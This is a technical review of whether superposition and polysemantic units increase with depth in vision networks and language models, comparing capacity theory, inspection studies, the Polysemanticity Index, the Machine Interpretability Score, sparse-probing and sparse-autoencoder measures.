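This calculation assumes that features occur independently, but real features don't. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues used perpendicular directions, where there was room, for features that tended to occur together, and opposite directions for features that never did. Superposition should therefore cause the least interference among mutually exclusive features, such as those that identify the current word.

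### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget. The capacity of feature i, which is the fraction of a dimension that it uses, is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum includes i itself. Capacity is 1 if no other direction overlaps wᵢ, 1/2 for each feature in an opposite pair, and 2/3 for each feature in the 120-degree code. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than d. In the rotated two-neuron code, both features have capacity 1 although both neurons are polysemantic, so capacity measures superposition and not polysemanticity.

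The loss is lowest when an extra sliver of capacity would be worth the same amount, λ, for every feature that has a fractional share. A feature worth more than λ even at full capacity gets its own dimension, and one worth less than λ even at zero gets nothing. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that must output a weighted sum of squared features, with weight vᵢ as the importance of feature i. Features share dimensions only if their kurtosis κ exceeds 3. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and large for a variable that is usually zero and occasionally far from it. When κ is above 3, the features that share are those with

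2λ/(κ − 1) < vᵢ < λ

A feature that is zero except on a fraction p of inputs, and normally distributed on those, has κ = 3/p. At p = 10%, the most important feature that shares dimensions can be about 15 times as important as the least important one that does. This range is about 150-fold at p = 1% and vanishes at p = 100%. Widening a layer gives it more dimensions to allocate and lowers λ, so some features that shared dimensions get their own, while others that were not represented begin to share.

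This can be linked to single units only if the layer has a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always active, every neuron handled one feature. When each feature was active 1% of the time, the neurons for the most important features mostly stayed monosemantic, while others became highly polysemantic. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

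### What changes from early to late layers

In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is because high-level features are rarer, as fewer places in an image contain a floppy ear than an edge. Early visual features also occur together. A patch of noisy texture contains both fine and coarse detail, so superposition would help little in a layer that must represent both.

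The argument is plausible, but Elhage and colleagues offered it to explain a trend they already knew about, so the InceptionV1 results are not a test of it. How rare a feature is also depends on the size of the region a unit responds to. A floppy ear is much more likely to appear in a patch that covers half the image than in a small one, so growing receptive fields could cancel some of the effect.

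Convolutional networks usually gain channels with depth, which should work against the trend. ResNet-50 goes from 256 channels at the end of its first stage to 2,048 at the end of its last, which lowers the estimated interference from 10 active features from 0.20 to 0.07. But in a toy model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, doubling the width doubled the number of features the model learned, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same. The wider layers of a classifier should therefore be less superposed only if the number of useful features grows more slowly than the width.

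Entanglement seems likely to be lower near the output of an image classifier. ResNet-50 sorts images into 1,000 categories, so the 2,048 channels in its final feature layer could give each category its own dimension. Fel and colleagues' dictionary for this layer has 10,000 entries, but that number is not a count of the layer's features.

Language models differ at both the input and the output. The largest GPT-2 model has 1,600 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even its input layer must represent far more tokens than it has dimensions. Only one token is present at each position, so the interference is tiny (about 1/√1,600, or 0.025). The first layers must then separate each token's meanings, such as "die" in English and in German, and each combination of token and meaning is very rare. Elhage and colleagues report that, in their experience, neurons in the first feed-forward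 layer are often extremely polysemantic, as expected from this argument.

At the output, the model must score every token in the vocabulary, so it is again short of dimensions. Liu and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, argue that overlap between features should make a model's loss fall in proportion to 1/width. In open language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. This is consistent with superposition at the output, but it doesn't show that overlap limits the models.

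### Polysemantic units in layers with enough room

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic by accident. Their network has at least as many neurons as features, and a penalty on activations pushes each feature to settle on a single neuron, usually the one that matched it best at random initialisation. Sometimes two features start out with the same best neuron. If their weights on it have opposite signs, the ReLU can keep them from interfering with each other, so nothing in training pushes either one to a different neuron.

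Counting pairs of features gives the expected number of polysemantic neurons. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs. In a layer of m neurons, the two features in a pair share a best neuron with probability 1/m, and their signs are opposite half the time. Multiplying these gives n²/4m, which agreed well with experiments using 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest of these layers, a quarter of the total, and 4 in the widest.

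The training inputs in these experiments contained only one feature at a time, so sharing a neuron between features never increased the loss. If the features sometimes appeared together, training would separate them, and the number of shared neurons could fall considerably. Unrelated features do rarely occur together in real data, but it is an open question how rarely they must do so for neurons to remain shared.

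Noise is another cause. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) considers dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction D of the units at each step. If a network stores information without redundancy, each layer loses a fraction D of what remains, so 20% dropout leaves about 11% after ten layers. If each layer spreads the information over enough units that the remaining ones can restore it, the network can retain 80% throughout. Spreading features over many units makes the units polysemantic. By this account, polysemanticity should be higher in layers where training adds noise, such as the fully connected layers at the end of classic image classifiers like AlexNet and VGG.

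Marshall and Kirchner also measured redundancy by how quickly the variance of the activations falls from one principal component to the next. A steep fall means the activations use only a few of the available directions. In an image autoencoder based on a ResNet, the fall was steep in the early layers, shallower in the middle and steep again at the end. However, the fall could also be steep because a layer represents few features, as in the late layers of a classifier that has compressed its classes, so a steep fall alone isn't enough to establish redundancy.

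### The predicted depth profiles

None of these accounts predicts a steady rise in entanglement for deep networks in general.

| Account | What it is about | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract features are rarer | Superposition, and polysemantic units with it | Low | Rising | Highest |
| Convolutional networks widen | Superposition | Highest | Lower | Lowest, if useful features run short |
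| Image classifiers have few classes | Superposition | No prediction | No prediction | Low |
| Language models handle a large vocabulary | Superposition | High | No prediction | High again near the output |
| Features collide at initialisation | Polysemantic units | Depends on features per unit | Depends on features per unit | Depends on features per unit |
| Noise rewards redundancy | Polysemantic units | High where training adds noise | High where training adds noise | High where training adds noise |

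Of these explanations, only feature rarity predicts that entanglement rises steadily with depth. In a convolutional classifier, width and the small number of classes also affect the trend. Comparing networks of equal depth but different width can separate the effect of rarity from that of width. Most transformer language models have the same width at every layer, so width can't explain a trend with depth in those models.

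## Do units in vision networks become more entangled with depth?

Published measurements disagree on whether units in vision networks become more polysemantic with depth, and none establishes a steady rise. Two results point to an increase, one from researchers who inspected the neurons of a single image classifier and the other from an index computed at two late stages of a ResNet-50. In a sweep of 835 networks, units on average became harder to interpret over the first fifth of a network, easier over most of the rest, and harder again at the very end. But the sweep measured how easily an observer can match images to a unit, and a polysemantic unit can still be easy to match.

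### Neurons in InceptionV1

Elhage and colleagues report that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, a 2014 network also known as GoogLeNet, clearly correspond to a single feature, such as a curve. Researchers found that polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers by studying neurons one at a time, mainly by looking at the images that activate each one most strongly.

This observation is qualitative, with no percentage of polysemantic neurons for each layer and no rule for how different two images must be before a neuron that responds to both counts as polysemantic. It also depends on people recognising what a neuron responds to, which is easier for a curve detector than for a late neuron. InceptionV1 may not be typical, since it had the most interpretable units on average of the 835 networks in the sweep.

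### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar, in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, replaced the human observer with an automatic score. For each channel of a ResNet-50, they found the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly in Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They passed each patch through CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, and sorted the 50 resulting vectors into two to five clusters, choosing the number that gave the best separation. They then computed three scores:

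- Cluster separation (S) measures how distinct the clusters are. For each patch, a is the average distance to the other patches in its cluster and b is the average distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette score is (b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over patches. It is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and close to 0 when there is no clear grouping.
- Class alignment (Q) measures how well the clusters match the classes of the images that the patches came from. It is 1 if each cluster corresponds to exactly one class and 0 if the clusters and classes are unrelated.
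- Text distinctness (D) measures how clearly each cluster can be named. It compares the cluster's average vector with 1,602 text prompts and takes the gap in similarity between the best match and the second best, averaged over clusters.

Gupta and Kumar estimated the chance value of each score from 20 randomised versions of the data. They subtracted the mean of the randomised scores from the real score, divided the result by the standard deviation of the randomised scores, and applied the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A calibrated score of 0.5 means the real score is no better than chance. The index is the product of the three calibrated scores, so it is about 0.125 by chance and at most 1.

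The index was higher in layer4, the last stage of the network, than in layer3. The channels with the highest index in layer3 responded to textures and simple patterns, such as fur, stripes and latticework, while those in layer4 responded to objects and their parts, such as dog faces and car wheels.

Gupta and Kumar also used the AUROC to measure how well the scores separate real channels from randomised ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real channel scores higher than a randomly chosen randomised one, so 0.5 is chance level.

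| Score | AUROC in layer3 | AUROC in layer4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.940 | 0.987 |
| Cluster separation only | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Class alignment only | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| Text distinctness only | 0.820 | 0.874 |

These values show that the top patches of most channels have some non-random structure, but not that this structure consists of unrelated features.

### Problems with the index

The randomisation for cluster separation cannot work as described. It multiplies all 50 vectors by the same random rotation matrix R, which leaves the similarity between any two of them unchanged, because (Rzᵢ)·(Rzⱼ) = zᵢ·zⱼ. The silhouette score depends only on these similarities, so rotation does not change it. The calibrated score would then be σ(0) = 0.5 for every channel, and its AUROC would be about 0.5. Clustering results may vary slightly between runs, but this should not favour the unrotated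 vectors. The reported values of 0.960 and 1.000 must therefore come from some other procedure, and it is unclear what cluster separation contributes to the index.

Class alignment could make the index rise with depth even if polysemanticity did not. Suppose half of a channel's patches show one breed of dog and half another. The clusters match the classes perfectly, so Q = 1, although the channel just responds to dogs. If a channel instead responds to foliage and brickwork, and both appear in the backgrounds of the same mixture of classes, Q is about 0, although foliage and brickwork are unrelated. Later channels in a classifier tend to follow the classes more closely, as the descriptions of layer3 and layer4 suggest, so they would score higher on Q for that reason alone.

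Text distinctness compares the best and second-best names for one cluster but never compares one cluster with another, so two clusters that both clearly show dogs could score highly. The 1,602 prompts cover 267 concepts, each phrased six ways. Unless Gupta and Kumar merged the phrasings, the best and second-best matches may often be the same concept in different words.

The index is also unstable for individual channels. With 10 patches per channel instead of 50, the ranking of channels had a correlation of only 0.21 with the original, and with 40 patches the correlation was only 0.42. Text-distinctness scores from two text encoders had a correlation of 0.21 across 200 channels. Differences between whole stages can still show up, because the noise in single scores averages out over a thousand or more channels. But a score that changes this much with the settings is weak evidence about what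 any particular channel responds to.

Gupta and Kumar ran a causal test on ten high-scoring channels in layer4, replacing the image patch that activated each channel most. A new patch from the same cluster raised the channel's activation by 0.15 of its typical range, while a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it significantly. A polysemantic channel should respond strongly to both clusters. The pasted patch may have clashed with its surroundings, but even so, the experiment does not show that the channels respond to two unrelated things.

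### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, asked whether someone who has seen examples of what activates a unit can predict its response to new images. Their score automates an experiment designed for people. A participant sees the images that activate the unit most (E₊) and those that activate it least (E₋). They then see two new images, one that activates the unit strongly (q₊) and one weakly (q₋), and have to say which belongs with E₊. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

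Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participant with DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look and that its developers tuned on human judgements. If f(q, e) is the similarity between images q and e, the calculation is as follows:

1. Let s(q, E) be the average of f(q, e) over all images e in the set E.
2. Let Δ(q) = s(q, E₊) − s(q, E₋), which is positive if q looks more like the strongly activating images.
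3. The probability of a correct answer is p = σ((Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋))/α), with α = 0.16.

The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such tasks. For example, if q₊ has an average similarity of 0.55 to the strongly activating images and 0.35 to the weakly activating ones, Δ(q₊) is 0.20. If those averages are 0.35 and 0.45 for q₋, Δ(q₋) is −0.10, and p is σ(0.30/0.16), or about 0.87. The published formula multiplies by α, but DreamSim's similarities are cosines, so multiplying by 0.16 could never give a p above about 0.66. Zimmermann and colleagues report many scores around 0.9, which are possible only if the formula divides by α.

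The machine score agrees well with human judgments. Its correlation with human scores from an earlier study was 0.80 across 767 units in nine networks, with about 30 participants per unit. Since 30 answers give a noisy estimate of how interpretable a unit is, even a perfect measure would reach a correlation of only about 0.82.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score on units that nobody had rated. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people to do the matching task. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units. The correlation between people's performance and the machine score was 0.85.

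### How the score changes with depth

Zimmermann and colleagues used an automated measure to score the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks, leaving out the first and last layer of each. Almost all the networks came from one public library, and all were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and most of the difference between networks came from their least interpretable units. In the networks whose scores varied most from unit to unit, a group of units scored just above 0.5, so the images gave almost no clue to what activates them.

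To study depth, they sorted the layers of all networks by relative depth, divided them into 30 groups of equal size, and averaged the scores in each group. They did this separately for several types of layer. The curves had similar shapes. The score started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, climbed steadily, and fell again in the last tenth. Because the climb spanned most of the network, the rank correlation between depth and score was 0.85 for convolutional and linear layers and 0.77 for batch normalisation layers. For group normalisation, a less common layer type, it was 0.

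These correlations describe the 30 averages and are weak evidence about any single layer. The averages all lie between about 0.78 and 0.90, so the effect of depth is modest compared with the spread among units in the same network. Networks with many layers contribute more points than shallow ones, and an average over 835 networks may hide networks with very different curves. Still, if units became steadily less interpretable with depth, the averages should show it. Instead, they show interpretability increasing over most of the network.

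Layer width might explain part of the climb. Units in wider layers were more interpretable, as the theory of superposition would predict if wide layers have room to give features their own units. The rank correlation between relative width and score was 0.70 for convolutional and linear layers and 0.50 for batch normalisation layers. But Zimmermann and colleagues had only five width groups in this analysis, and a random ordering of five groups gives a rank correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time. Convolutional networks also usually widen towards the end, so depth could be producing the correlation with width, or width the correlation with depth.

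One result suggests that width is not the whole explanation. The score also rose with depth in layer normalisation layers, with a rank correlation of 0.85. These layers are most common in transformers, and most vision transformers have the same width throughout. The evidence isn't decisive, because some convolutional networks also use layer normalisation.

### Interpretability during training

Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and scored its units after each epoch. The average score was already above chance before training, when the units' responses seemed to depend strongly on colour. It jumped to about 0.93 during the first epoch, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy kept rising. The gain in the first epoch came mostly from later layers, while early layers did not improve.

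They hypothesise that this happens because the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people find easy to understand, and later replaces them with more complex ones. This agrees with Fel and colleagues' finding that complex features tend to emerge later in training. It would also explain why more accurate networks had less interpretable units on average, with a correlation of about −0.5 across the 835 networks.

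So the score falls when units become more complex, even if they don't respond to more unrelated things. A unit that responds to any blue region and one that responds to a specific type of joint between two animal limbs could both be monosemantic, but the first would be much easier to interpret.

### Easy-to-match units are not necessarily monosemantic

The formula shows how far the two properties can diverge. Suppose two images of the same kind of thing have a similarity of 0.7 and two unrelated images have a similarity of 0.3. Suppose also that the weakly activating images are unrelated to everything else, and that q₋ is equally similar to both sets, so Δ(q₋) is 0.

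| Strongly activating images | Average similarity of q₊ to them | p |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of thing, all alike | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Two unrelated kinds of thing, half of each | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| One abstract category whose members look different | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The polysemantic unit in the second row scores lower than the simple monosemantic one, so polysemanticity reduces the score. But the polysemantic unit scores higher than the monosemantic unit in the third row, whose images belong together for reasons that visual similarity only partly captures. If late units in a classifier group images by category, and images in the same category can look quite different, abstraction could cause the drop in score over the last tenth of the network. Polysemanticity could also cause it, and we can't distinguish the two from the score alone.

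The choice of images also affects how monosemantic a unit appears. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the images with the highest activations with those with the lowest, so they mostly measured how a unit behaves at its extremes. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and other features with smaller weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its main feature, and the others appear only at moderate activations, so the neuron would look monosemantic in the matching task. The Polysemanticity Index uses only the top 50 patches and can miss the weaker features in the same way, as Gupta and Kumar acknowledge.

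The two methods also show the observer different images. The matching task uses whole images and averages each channel over all positions, whereas the index uses crops the size of the channel's receptive field. This difference in image content could make the methods disagree about the same channel.

### Scores for late layers of transformers

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) developed a method that splits a polysemantic unit into several subunits whose activations add up to the original. For comparison, they also scored the original units, mostly in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Their two main automatic measures run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more monosemantic units.

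The coherence score measures how similar the layer's activation vectors are across the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly. The single-concept score, SIM@1, covers a unit's whole range of activity. It is the correlation, across new images, between the unit's activation and the estimated strength of the one concept that best describes the unit.

In the base-size DINOv2, the original units' coherence score fell slightly, from 37.0 at layer 10 to 36.2 at layer 12, the last layer, while their single-concept score rose slightly, from 9.0 to 10.5. A third layer had a coherence score of 30.7, so coherence can vary more across layers than it does between layers 10 and 12. The data include no early layers, so they don't show how the scores change over the full depth of the network.

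The single-concept scores are low in absolute terms. A score of 10.5 means a correlation of about 0.1 between a unit's activation and the best single concept, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variance. Scores this low could mean that nearly every unit in the last layer is highly polysemantic, but they could also arise without any superposition. The units are the 768 outputs that a feed-forward network adds to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so a feature could be spread over many of them.

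The coherence score is also hard to compare across layers because it measures similarity in each layer's own activation space. If all the activation vectors in a layer point in roughly the same direction, any 100 images will look coherent. This can matter a lot when comparing architectures. ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, had a coherence score of only 9.9, compared with 30 to 37 for the transformers, but it had the highest single-concept score, 18.2 against 9 to 12. The choice of measure therefore determines whether this comparison supports the common description of vision transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks.

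The measures also give different results for sparse autoencoders, which are designed to produce more monosemantic units than the original layer. In DINOv2, five of seven types of sparse autoencoder had coherence scores between 48 and 57, well above the 36.2 of the original units, and the other two did worse. In an exploratory test, Zimmermann and colleagues compared a layer's own units with the entries of two types of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference in the Machine Interpretability Score. They studied a different network, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the matching task may miss the kind of entanglement that sparse autoencoders are meant to remove.

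Another way to measure entanglement is to count how many groups of inputs activate a unit, but the count depends heavily on the settings. Bağcı and colleagues group a unit's strongest activations by which units in the previous layer caused them, using an algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself. In one configuration, this split 673 of the 768 units in the last layer of DINOv2 into multiple groups. But they had tuned this configuration to give about four groups per unit, and they could raise or lower this average by changing the minimum group size. Showing that late units respond to more concepts than early ones would require using the same settings at every layer, and evidence that those settings are comparable across layers with very different activations.

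Many methods for finding the concepts behind a unit either fix the number of groups in advance or rely on rules that work for only one type of network. *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) chooses the number of groups separately for each neuron and uses the same procedure for convolutional networks and transformers, so researchers can compare polysemanticity across depth in both. The Polysemanticity Index can't do this as it stands, because it always divides a channel's patches into at least two groups. Even a channel that responds only to dog faces gets split, in one case by pose and viewpoint.

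### Comparing the measurements

| Measurement | Networks | Depths compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of neurons (Elhage and colleagues) | InceptionV1 | Early and late layers | More polysemantic neurons in later layers, with no percentages |
| Polysemanticity Index (Gupta and Kumar) | ResNet-50 | Last two stages | Higher in the last stage |
| Machine Interpretability Score (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 835 networks | All layers except the first and last | High, lower by a fifth of the way in, then rising, with a drop in the last tenth |
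| Coherence and single-concept scores (Bağcı and colleagues) | Mostly DINOv2 | Late layers only | Small changes in opposite directions between layers 10 and 12 |

The results for ResNet-50 and the 835 networks may conflict less than they seem to. In ResNet-50, layer3 ends at the 40th of 49 convolutional layers, a relative depth of about 0.8, and layer4 ends at a relative depth of 1. Across the 835 networks, interpretability is still rising at 0.8 and falls in the last tenth. Comparing the outputs of layer3 and layer4 would therefore compare a point near the peak with one at the bottom of the final drop. If ResNet-50 follows the average curve, both studies could be right that units are harder to interpret at the end of layer4 than at the end of layer3, but the decline between those two points would not reflect the trend in most of the network.

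The sweep also agrees in part with the observation about InceptionV1. Units in the earliest layers are easy to interpret in both, and they become harder to interpret over the first fifth of the average network. But the sweep then finds a steady improvement that the InceptionV1 account doesn't describe. One possible reason is that the matching task gives a high score to any late unit whose strongest images look alike, even if the unit also responds more weakly to something unrelated. A person who examined such a unit closely might call it polysemantic.

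## Does entanglement rise with depth in language models?

In language models, the evidence is closer to the reverse of the common claim that entanglement rises with depth. The clearest signs of superposition come from roughly the first quarter of the layers, and the neurons that look most monosemantic come from the middle. Superposition may increase again near the end, but the evidence for this comes from a six-layer model. Few studies repeat one measurement at every layer, and those that do mostly use small models.

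### Probes limited to a few neurons

An ordinary linear probe uses every neuron in a layer, so it cannot show whether one neuron or a thousand carry a feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best predicts the feature. The drop in accuracy as k is lowered from 256 to 1 shows how many neurons the feature needs. They tested more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed feed-forward neurons just after the nonlinearity, where the layer has a privileged basis.

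Finding the best k neurons among thousands is a hard search problem. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the feature. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best subset of these. For larger k, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time.

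They scored each probe by F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Precision P is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, and recall R is the share of the feature's occurrences that the probe finds. Suppose a test set contains the phrase "social security" 100 times, and a neuron fires on all 100 and on 100 other inputs. Then R = 1, P = 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. A polysemantic neuron gives high recall and low precision, but so does a monosemantic neuron that responds to a broader feature than the one tested.

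### Phrase neurons in early layers

Language models receive "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something different from its parts. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 such compounds, using pairs that share only one of the two words as negative examples. They found many single neurons that separated the compounds from the negative examples almost perfectly. But on a much wider sample of text, the same neurons fired on many different unrelated phrases. In the 70-million-parameter model, one neuron in layer 1 (counting from 0) responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". This could not show up in the original test because the negative examples included no unrelated phrases.

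This neuron's strongest activations would also have been misleading. Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 fell on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who labelled the neuron from them would have called it a detector of a German word.

Several such neurons can still identify a phrase together. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fire on "social security". Other inputs also activate each neuron, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. A rough calculation shows why. If each of three neurons fires on a random 1,000 out of a million phrases, about three unrelated phrases will activate two of the neurons, but the expected number that activate all three is only 0.001. Only one such phrase can end at a given position,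 so two phrases also never interfere with each other there.

The fact that a probe needs several neurons to detect a feature is not enough to show superposition. A model could represent "living female footballer" with one monosemantic neuron for each of the three properties, and a probe would need all three. The evidence for superposition in the compound words is that each neuron also fires on unrelated phrases.

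### How strong is the evidence for the first quarter?

Gurnee and colleagues show examples of phrase neurons only from layers 1 to 3 of a 16-layer model, so they used the weights to compare early layers with later ones. In an idealised model of how a layer could pack many phrase detectors into few dimensions, the neurons have large input weights and large negative biases, which keep them inactive unless the right inputs arrive together. The researchers multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias, for every layer of all seven models. The early layers stood out sharply, and the researchers concluded that the first 25% of the feed-forward layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

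The sweep covers every layer, but the measurement is indirect because a monosemantic phrase detector could have similar weights. If a and b are 1 when the first and second words are present and 0 otherwise, ReLU(a + b − 1) is positive only when both are present. Its bias is negative, and scaling up the weights and bias makes the response stronger. The statistic could therefore reflect how many early neurons detect specific combinations of tokens, without showing how many combinations each one detects. The firing on unrelated phrases is more direct evidence of entanglement, but Gurnee and colleagues did not count such neurons layer by layer.

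### Context neurons in middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues expected monosemantic neurons to represent the context of a passage, such as its language, because this information matters for nearly every token and so may justify a dedicated neuron. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and probed for the passage's human language, its programming language or the type of document it came from. They found neurons that were active almost only in French text, in Go code or in US patent documents. These neurons were mostly in the middle layers. The Go neuron is in layer 6 of the 16-layer model, a relative depth of 0.4. Many programming languages use the word "return", but this neuron responds to it only in Go.

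They then set individual context neurons to zero and measured the change in the model's prediction loss. The loss rose in the matching context and hardly changed elsewhere. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons, the loss rose by 0.2%. Larger models seem to depend less on any one such neuron.

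These results do not prove that the neurons are monosemantic, as Gurnee and colleagues stress. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons do not fire inside comments. A neuron may also respond to something so rare that a random sample never includes it. In one test, a probe for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, although titles accounted for fewer than half of the neuron's activations. The other activations were on section titles, so this neuron was probably monosemantic, but for a broader feature. The F1 would have been just as high if those activations had been on unrelated text.

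The contrast between early and middle layers also comes from two searches for different kinds of features. The compound-word search looked for phrases, which are numerous but individually rare, and the context search looked for a small set of common, important properties. The theory of superposition predicts shared neurons for the first kind and dedicated neurons for the second at any depth. The middle layers may also contain many polysemantic neurons, and the study doesn't report what percentage of neurons are polysemantic in any layer.

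A depth profile from a small model may not hold for a large one, because the number of neurons a feature needs can also change with model size. Compound words and parts of speech needed a similar number of neurons in small and large models, while programming languages and facts about people generally needed fewer in larger ones. Some features needed more. For example, a small model may have one neuron for text in capitals, whereas a larger one can have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

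### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a measure of superposition that can be computed for every layer in the same way. It starts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the layer:

1. Add up the activation of each dictionary entry over a large sample of inputs.
2. Divide by the total for all entries. This gives each entry's share pᵢ, and the shares add up to 1.
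3. Calculate the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is high when many entries have similar shares.
4. The number of effective features is F = e^H, and the measure of superposition is ψ = F/N, where N is the number of neurons.

If n entries have equal shares, F is exactly n. Unequal shares give a smaller number. The following example has a dictionary of four entries for a layer of two neurons:

| Entry | Total activation | Share p | −p ln p |
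|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.500 | 0.347 |
| B | 20 | 0.250 | 0.347 |
| C | 10 | 0.125 | 0.260 |
| D | 10 | 0.125 | 0.260 |
| Sum | 80 | 1 | 1.213 |

Here F = e^1.213, or about 3.36, and ψ = 1.68. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so a ψ above 1 means superposition.

This differs from the usual definition, which counts every feature, common or rare. If A had 97% of the activation and the other three entries 1% each, F would be 1.18 and ψ only 0.59, even though the layer would still represent four features in two dimensions. So ψ can miss superposition among rare features, where it is most likely to occur according to the theory.

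To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that squeeze 20 features into five neurons, with sparsity ranging from almost none to almost complete. They calculated a reference value from each model's weights, where the overlaps between features are visible. They then calculated ψ from a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations, as one would for a real network. The two values had a correlation of 0.94, so the measure can rank these models reliably, but the correlation does not show that ψ = 2 means twice as many features as neurons.

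The result also depends on the autoencoder. In a small network trained on parity problems, F levelled off as the dictionary grew when the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing, probably because the autoencoder split single features into several entries. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing values of ψ only between networks or layers analysed with the same settings.

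### The profile of Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to all six layers of Pythia-70M, using autoencoders from Samuel Marks and colleagues with 32,768 entries each. Feed-forward outputs had the most effective features, followed by the residual stream, then attention outputs. The count rose in the early layers to a peak at feed-forward layer 1, a relative depth of 0.2. It then fell through the middle of the network, rose again and fell at the end.

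The figure caption puts the peak at 10,000 features, "20× neurons", but the text puts it at 5,600 effective features, out of 21,000 entries that were active at all. The feed-forward output has 512 dimensions, so these counts work out to about 20 and 11 features per dimension. The text also uses the factor of 20, which fits only the larger count. However, the 512 dimensions are not the layer's neurons. The whole model has about 12,000 neurons, or roughly 2,000 per layer, so there would be about 5 or 3 features per neuron. The two feature counts leave the height of the peak uncertain by a factor of nearly two, but ψ is well above 1 in every version.

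The peak's position agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' conclusion about the first quarter of the layers, and the method used to find it does not rely on the weights of individual neurons. The second rise is new and does not fit a simple contrast between early and middle layers. But because there are only six layers, the first fall, the second rise and the final fall each depend on one or two measurements, and Bereska and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

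They compare the profile with the hump in intrinsic dimension that Ansuini and colleagues found in image classifiers. It more closely matches what Cheng and colleagues found in language models, where intrinsic dimension also had a second peak near the output. But the main peak in those models came later than the one here, and intrinsic dimension is not a count of features, so even this agreement is weak support.

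### Reconstruction error at each layer

Another way to compare layers is to train an autoencoder on each one, with the same dictionary size and number of active entries, and measure how much of the activations it fails to explain. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, 2025) did this for the residual stream of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 entries and exactly 32 active per token. They left out the last layer, which they expected to have a different structure because it holds only the model's predictions for the next token. They also measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the real activations.

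| Layer | Relative depth | Unexplained variance | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.7% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10.1% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 10.2% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 9.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 13.6% | 0.37 |

The unexplained variance doubles from the first layer to the fifth, with a small dip on the way. The increase in loss peaks in the middle instead, so some smaller errors affect the model's predictions more than larger ones.

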